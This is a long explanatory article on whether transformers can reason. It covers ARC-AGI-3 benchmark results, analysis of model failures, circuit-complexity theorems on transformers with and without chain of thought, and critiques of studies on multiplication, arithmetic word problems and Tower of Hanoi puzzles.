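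Counting actions is a practical stand-in for the experience term in Chollet's formula, since each action yields a little information about the game. It also means that trying everything lowers a model's score. Thinking isn't counted, however, so a model can write thousands of tokens before each move without losing points.

At the release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A much simpler system had scored 12.58% in a preview contest the previous summer. It was a small image-processing network that learned, as it played, which actions would change the screen. That contest used only three hidden games, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

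### What the models were doing wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Because ARC Prize records every move, it could look for the reasons behind these low scores. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays. A person then checked the findings.

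Most often, the models identified what an action did but not its purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus had identified which action turned the bucket by the fourth move and had observed another action apply paint by the sixth. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. This is very close to Chollet's description of fetching a stored program, in this case the wrong one, because the games looked alike.

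Even winning a level could mislead the models. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. That level was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter, but the next required pushing shapes into matching places. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and stick to it, whether or not it was correct. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the correct idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about reflections, it named the mirror effect, then went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because its normal runs did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to ask for fuller explanations in a separate mode.

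### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In February 2026, according to a forum discussion involving intenex and others, Chollet had predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and that scores would rise quickly if the big labs aimed at it directly. It took just over five months from the release. These are some of the scores on ARC Prize's results page:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
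|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
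| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The jump in score from Sol to Astra is partly due to the harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol was tested with the standard harness and Astra with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Astra still scored 62.7% with the standard harness, eight times Sol's score.

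The number of actions Astra took is more surprising than its score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player. The test's makers had expected that even a model that could finish the games would have to explore much more than a person does, and that this would continue to separate people from AI. They now find that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

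Astra could keep notes from one turn to the next, while people played without a scratch pad. Even so, Astra needed less experience than people did by the test's own measure, which goes against the strong form of Chollet's criticism, that language models need a great deal of experience for each new skill.

Smaller models score far lower. Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both came out after Astra and scored under 3%. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, but it can't explain all of it. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that barely finished every level would still score about 4%. Both models must therefore have left some levels unfinished.

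Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. Exploring an unfamiliar game may require something that static puzzles don't. Or small models may owe more of their ARC-AGI-2 scores to practice on similar puzzles, as the makers suspect. The scores fit either explanation, but they do show that not every current reasoning model has the ability that ARC-AGI-3 measures.

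### The cost of a game

Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. On those figures, Astra cost roughly twenty times as much per game as a person who finished it.

Most of the human fee pays for someone's time, so ARC Prize also calculated the cost of the energy a person's brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is equivalent to 0.6 cents of electricity over a 90-minute session, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra looks enormously wasteful beside that figure, partly because its price covers hardware and profit as well as power. Comparing fees is fairer for someone deciding which to hire, though the result will change as prices do.

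Cost matters to the wider argument because "efficiency" can mean several things. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost by more than a thousandfold. Chollet's formula doesn't capture this difference because it counts information, not money or computation. So even after Astra, a critic who calls transformers inefficient can still be right about money and energy, while being wrong about the number of moves needed to learn a game.

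### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system has general intelligence. It says the same about Astra, though it calls the model meaningful progress towards generalisation. The games are small, with fixed goals and consistent rules, while the real world is messier. Marcus also found the result impressive but did not accept it as proof, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

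Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's report on Astra before it came out, so he presumably has no strong objection to that verdict. A TechRadar column from October, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026), repeats his better-known criticism that OpenAI set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years. He made that remark before o3, so it isn't a response to the latest models.

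It is harder to tell how much relevant knowledge Astra had before it played the games. The action count measures experience in the new game, but Chollet's formula also divides by priors, which no benchmark score measures. In April the test's makers argued that reasoning models do well only where they already have broad knowledge of a field and where training can check their answers exactly. If Astra had never practised on anything like these games, its score is strong evidence against that view. But the score is consistent with it if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, because short puzzle games would then have become another such field. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games very different from the public ones, and it aims to discount systems built specially for the test on its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data.

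Critics also question Chollet's definition of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his approach may be so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzles that it measures little besides aptitude for them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet anticipated part of this criticism in 2019, when he admitted that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else. He compared his hopes to those of Allen Newell, who in 1973 expected progress in chess to bring progress on thinking in general.

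When o3 arrived, Chollet offered a different criterion. He said we would know we had general intelligence when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This lets him follow each solved test with another without contradicting himself, but it also means that no single score could prove him wrong. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Ordinary people don't find either easy, so a model could fail such a test without showing the gap that Chollet's criterion describes.

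## Is a transformer's ability to reason limited in principle?

A benchmark score describes one model with one set of weights. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, have worked on the more general question of which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. Their theorems are the most rigorous support for the claim that the design lacks something, but people often cite them as proving more than they do.

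### Shallow circuits

The theory compares a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates through which signals travel in one direction. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

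TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length n and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Each gate can have any number of inputs. Roughly speaking, a problem is in TC0 if enough simple processors working in parallel could solve it in a fixed number of rounds.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Only attention combines information from the whole text. It does this by averaging n numbers, which majority gates can do at a fixed depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Stacking 61 layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't depend on the length of the text.

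The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for a text of n tokens, enough to point to any position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens). With unlimited precision, a network could pack the whole text into one number and the limit would disappear, but no real machine has such precision. With a fixed number of bits, the limit is tighter. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) places such transformers in AC0, the same class without majority gates.

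Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that made transformers successful. Hardware can process all the positions in a text at the same time, which makes training on huge amounts of text practical. They suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

### Five cups

Imagine five cups in a row, and someone who keeps swapping two of them:

| Swap positions | Order afterwards |
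|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

If the first two swaps trade places, the final order is E D A B C instead, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. A light switch is easier, because the light's final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even, and a shallow circuit can count all the presses at once.

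Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use this kind of puzzle to show what the theorem rules out. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five objects through a series of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that some NC1 problems lie outside TC0. If they are right, tracking five cups is one of those problems, and no transformer that answers immediately can do it for every number of swaps, whatever its weights.

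More ordinary tasks have the same structure, such as following characters in a story who trade coins, finding the value of a variable in a program, or tracking a chess game from moves recorded only by their starting and finishing squares. Critics who say that transformers can't keep track of the state of the world can therefore cite a theorem in support of their claim.

Merrill and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to S4 and Mamba, two popular alternatives to transformers that carry a running state through the text. In their experiments, neither these models nor transformers learned a close variant of the five-object problem with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network, an older design, learned it with one layer.

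### How far a fixed depth reaches

Two neighbouring swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement even before the order of the cups is known, so the swaps don't have to be applied one at a time. With eight swaps, one round of pairing leaves four rearrangements, a second leaves two and a third leaves one. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

Transformers can learn this method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on such puzzles, then replaced parts of their internal vectors to see which ones affected the answer. In some models, each position held the combined effect of the last two rearrangements after one pairing step, the last four after the next, and so on. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders, then used pairing to find the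 right one among the remaining 60. The second method was sometimes less reliable on long sequences. They found no evidence that any model went through the rearrangements one by one.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how long an input a transformer with a given number of layers can handle. Their construction works for any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could do while reading one symbol at a time, including the cup task. With 32 layers it handles up to 107 symbols, and with 80 layers up to 440,000. Every four extra layers double the length, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers would be enough for about 16,000 rearrangements of the cups.

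These figures show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training a chatbot would find them. However, when Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard problems of this type, the number of layers the models needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicted.

### Writing the steps down

A transformer that writes a chain of thought can write down the order of the cups after each swap, as in the table, instead of combining swaps in pairs. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so it takes a small, fixed amount of work, and the model writes 1,000 lines for 1,000 swaps.

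Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
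| About n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

The last result comes from having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the transformer outputs the symbol the head wrote and the direction it moved.

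The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out from its own notes what the current cell contains. First it adds up all the moves to find where the head is. If the head started at cell 1 and moved right, right and left, it is now at cell 2. Then the transformer finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was at cell 2 and reads the symbol written there. Finally, it applies a rule from the table, which is stored in its weights, to get the next step.

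So a transformer with no limit on how much it writes can compute anything other computers can. The critics' strongest claim, that some computations are beyond the design, holds only for transformers that answer at once. Real models have a limited context window, but real computers have limited memory too. The amount of computation required is a more serious concern, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

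### Can training find a method that works at any length?

Those proofs construct the weights by hand. A real model has to learn its weights from examples of limited length and then use them on longer problems. This ability is called length generalization, and Lake and Baroni's transformer lacked it when it scored zero on the longer SCAN commands.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied an idealised learner. It sees every correct chain of thought up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all, from a class whose behaviour may not depend too closely on absolute positions. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, this learner is guaranteed to generalise to any length only on problems in TC0, however long the chain of thought. On a problem outside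 TC0, even a learner trained on longer examples will fail at some greater length.

In the proof, Alice has the problem and Bob has to write the chain of thought. The methods that this learner can reliably extend to new lengths consist of counting how often things occur and looking at nearby tokens. Alice therefore only needs to send Bob a fixed number of counts, which takes about log n bits. This step adapts a theorem from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). With so few bits, the number of possible messages is at most a fixed power of n. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up Bob's final answer in a table, so the problem must already be in TC0.

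In practice, transformers have trouble finding the information they need. A model has to locate the 37th swap in the prompt to carry it out, and it has to find the latest entry about a cup among many similar ones to know what the cup contains. Neither skill reliably extends to longer texts.

Kraus and colleagues get around the first problem by giving each position a unique marker, such as <37>, that the model can match wherever it occurs. For the second, the model records changes instead of current values. Suppose box A starts with a book, and the record says "book to apple", "apple to cat" and "cat to apple". The model can then keep a balance for each object:

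balance = 1 if the box started with it + times it came in − times it went out

The book has a balance of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the cat has 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the apple has 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The box must therefore contain the apple, and the model can work this out without identifying which entry came last. With these two changes and an unlimited supply of markers, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. For a machine with one tape, it writes just four tokens per step.

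The researchers then trained small transformers, with six layers and 25 million weights, on three tasks. In each case they trained on problems of length up to 30 and tested up to 60:

| Task | Result of changing the format |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even | Recording changes worked up to twice the training length, while the ordinary chain of thought failed |
| Evaluating nested AND, OR and NOT formulas | Markers brought a clear improvement |
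| Tracking five objects through swaps | Markers worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved the results further |

The five-object task was the hardest to train. When the training length rose to 50, only one run with both changes generalised, and the researchers suspect their models needed more training. They also reported only the best three runs for each format, choosing them partly by accuracy on longer problems, so a typical run would do worse.

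Using numbers as markers in the prompt also helped three existing models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B. Without markers, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing on the longer problems because they stopped following the instructions. All three are far behind the models of autumn 2026, and the paper has no results for a current reasoning model.

Every real vocabulary is finite. Kraus and colleagues point out that a model with a context window of N tokens needs only N/2 markers, but a million-token window would still require 500,000, about four times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's whole vocabulary. A model could write its markers in digits, but digits are a fixed vocabulary, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

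### Combining two facts

Another argument is based on how much information can pass from one part of a text to another. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a text that lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires composing two functions, "mother of" and "profession of".

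Suppose the transformer has only one layer. The list of professions affects the answer only through its share of the attention average, which amounts to d + 1 numbers in each head: d for the weighted sum of the values and one for the sum of the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer can therefore carry at most H(d + 1)p bits from that list. The share can depend on the question, but not on who John's mother is, because that fact is in the other list. It would have to cover every possible mother, which takes about n log₂ n bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

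H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The 2017 transformer has 8 heads with 64 numbers each, and the calculation counts one extra number per head. At 32 bits per number, one layer can carry 8 × 65 × 32 = 16,640 bits, so the theorem applies once there are about 1,600 people. With 3,200 people and random relationships, Peng and colleagues' formula implies that the layer gets at least 18% of such questions wrong.

Unlike the argument about the cups, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. But a second layer removes the problem in this example: the first layer can find that John's mother is Helen, and the second can look up Helen's profession, much as two layers found the word "drawer" earlier. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the argument to any fixed number of layers by using longer chains of functions. A single-layer model can also overcome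 the limit by writing down "Helen" as an intermediate step, though Peng and colleagues prove that it must write many more tokens when the chain is long.

They present their theorem as a possible root cause of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. In one of their examples, a model got the birthday of Chopin's father wrong even though the prompt contained both facts it needed. A prompt with two facts is far too small for the theorem to apply, so something else must have caused that mistake.

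### Repeating the layers

A transformer can also get more depth without writing anything, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers call such a model a looped, universal or recurrent-depth transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation of how far depth reaches was about these models. Repeating a fixed block about log n times is enough to track the cups through a sequence of length n, so a looped transformer needs far fewer repeats than an ordinary one needs written steps.

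Looping can also help a model combine facts stored in its weights. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". An ordinary transformer identifies John Lennon in its early layers and must then retrieve the fact about his wife, Yoko Ono, in a later layer. If training stored that fact only in the early layers, the model can't use it, because the computation has already passed them. A looped transformer runs the early layers again, so it can retrieve the fact then.

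In one experiment, transformers learned 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained on questions that combined two facts, but 5% of the facts never appeared in those questions. The experiment tested whether the models could combine these facts with each other. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely, and so did one with eight layers. A four-layer model with its layers run twice, which takes as much computation as the eight-layer model, learned to do it, and running the layers four times made learning faster. The ability appeared very late, after roughly a hundred times as many passes through the data as the model needed to memorise its training set.

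A second experiment used longer chains of facts. Models trained on chains of up to 12 facts could handle up to 19 when they ran more loops than usual at test time. But too many loops made the answers worse, a problem the researchers call overthinking. A rule that stopped the loops once the model was confident helped but didn't fully solve this. The models were tiny and trained on artificial data, so the results show that the mechanism works, but not how much it would improve a large language model.

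### From the theorems to real models

Most of these limits are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the input grows without end. Merrill and Sabharwal say in their first paper that transformers may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. An earlier theorem states that transformers cannot tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, but Peng and colleagues note that it applies only to unrealistically long inputs. Other researchers have built transformers that do the task reliably for all practical purposes. The theorems also concern perfect accuracy on every possible input, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time fails by this standard, although it could be very useful.

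The cups argument also assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it does, tracking the cups isn't out of reach. The limit is proven for networks with a fixed number of bits, because tracking five objects is outside AC0. But deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s is also outside AC0, and miscounting an extremely long string wouldn't show that a model can't reason.

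The theorem doesn't rule out multi-digit addition, although Yuan and colleagues' survey lists it among the tasks that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute without extra steps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal cite proofs that TC0 circuits can add up a whole list of long numbers. If a model makes mistakes in addition, the cause must therefore lie in its training, its size or the way it reads digits.

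People have similar limits. Hardly anyone could glance at a list of 1,000 swaps and name the final order, or multiply two twenty-digit numbers without paper. We work through such problems step by step, often writing down the intermediate results, and it would be odd to deny a transformer the same help. A critic can reply that a person can follow a few dozen swaps silently because the brain keeps feeding its activity back into itself, while a standard transformer has to pass each new step through a written token or fit all the steps into its layers. That is a fair reason to prefer looped designs, but it concerns how the work gets done and how much computation it takes, rather than whether a transformer can do it. The practical limit on reasoning without written steps is also still moving. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI,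 November 2026) reports that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

Kraus and colleagues' theorem is harder to set aside, because the limit it proves applies even when a model can write out its steps. But the theorem only removes a guarantee. It doesn't prove that a given model will fail at any length people use. It also assumes an idealised learner, and the researchers say it remains an open question how ordinary gradient descent could achieve reliable length generalization. Their remedy is mostly a better way of taking notes, which a model could learn from suitable training data without any new part in the network.

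## What do the failures of trained models on reasoning problems show?

The theorems describe what a transformer could do with the best possible weights, but critics more often cite experiments on trained models. The three they cite most are a 2023 study of long multiplication, a 2024 study of school arithmetic and Apple's 2025 study of puzzles. The models in all three are now well out of date, but people still disagree about why they failed, and the reason affects what to expect from newer models.

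### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose multiplication for *Faith and Fate* because it consists of many easy steps. Working out 7 × 49 takes two single-digit products, a carry and an addition. Bigger numbers need more steps but no new kind of step, so a person who has learned the method for three-digit numbers can also use it for five-digit numbers.

GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems correctly. To rule out lack of practice as the cause of such errors, the researchers trained the older GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which included most of the possible pairs up to three digits by three digits. It scored almost perfectly on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions led to the same result. The researchers also tested whether the general rule would eventually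 emerge by training it for 60 passes through the problems without worked solutions, which cost $50,000, but it still failed on larger problems.

Even when an answer was wrong, its first and last digits were often right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (in 7 × 49, the 3 comes from 7 × 9 = 63), so a network can learn a shortcut for it. Dziri and colleagues also linked correct answers to training examples that contained the same partial calculations. They concluded that transformers match familiar pieces of a calculation instead of following a procedure, and that writing out the steps would not solve the problem.

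Marcus drew a similar lesson from MathGLM, a model with two billion weights, trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did steadily worse on bigger numbers. In *Math is hard* (2023), he argued that such a model never learns an abstract rule for multiplication, while a pocket calculator is built with one and scores 100%.

Writing out the steps helped a great deal. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.2% with maximal reasoning, so the benefit varied a lot between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication, but every model failed at 15 digits. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit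 products for two three-digit numbers, 64 for two eight-digit numbers and 225 for two 15-digit numbers. The models could handle far longer calculations than in 2023, but they still failed when the calculation was long enough.

Small models that answer at once still fail in much the way Dziri and colleagues described. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models with no room for working. One, Qwen3.5-2B, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The network seems to get the answer's rough size and some of its properties right without having an exact method. The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the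 Llama and Gemma models, so it may have more to do with how one company trains its models than with transformers.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of about 8,000 school arithmetic problems, and some of them may have leaked into training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them.

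Changing the names in the questions lowered scores only a little, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests they had seen some of the originals in training. GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, since every version of a question needs the same steps.

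Chance alone could produce a spread of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread therefore shows that these models made mistakes but gives little information about how they reason.

The study's other experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers gave each problem an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Clauses like this cut Phi-3-mini's score by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, did significantly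 worse. Several models did no better when they were first shown eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models learned to turn every number into an operation because their training problems contained only information needed for the answer. That is a failure of understanding, but different training data might fix it without any change to the network. The newest models the study tested were o1-preview and o1-mini, among the first reasoning models, so its scores are a poor guide to how models in 2026 would do.

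### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

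M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take just over a million.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on this puzzle and three others. Each model had to list all its moves, and a simulator checked them. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference.

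In another puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the version with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He accepted that Apple's argument is weakened by the fact that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such tedious problems for them.

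Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a rebuttal written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One complaint was that the longest solutions didn't fit within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, but 13 need about 82,000. Apple later removed the results for more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there.

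Lawsen also suggested that models cut their lists short by choice, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did list would have been correct.

When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. The models had clearly learned the method, which is in many textbooks, but Apple had tested whether they could carry it out.

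Lawsen was right that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Apple had counted those cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs. But Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, soon ran the solvable versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

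On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with about eight or more disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

### How a small error rate can look like a collapse

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a system that really reasoned would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse is a sign of shallow pattern matching.

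That doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model makes every move correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of success is then p to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99.5% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% | 97% |
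| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Adding five disks or fewer takes a model with 99.5% accuracy per move from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding, although its error rate per move stays the same. Making errors ten times rarer lets the model handle only three or four more disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors like these don't fit real data very well. In their account, attention picks up a little of the wrong tokens at each step. These small errors add up over the length of the task, c, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which an error can push the answer. If there are two such directions, it simplifies to

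accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models an explicit method and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve, even though the models didn't have to discover a solution. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt forced the model to use a single method, so the model may have been switching methods for different lengths.

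The theory also led to a successful prediction, which matters because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit data for the wrong reason. If irrelevant digits cause the errors, labelling each digit should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials, which attach each digit to a power of x, such as x² for the hundreds digit. It then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

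This explanation partly supports Marcus, since a program that looks up a variable doesn't pick up a little of every other variable. But it makes the weakness a matter of error rates, and errors can be reduced or corrected. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle by making a separate call to a model for each move and repeating the call until one answer was k votes ahead. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and all the wrong calls give the same answer. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves. Without voting, the same model would complete the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. But ordinary software splits up the task, so the result doesn't show that a transformer could solve the puzzle alone.

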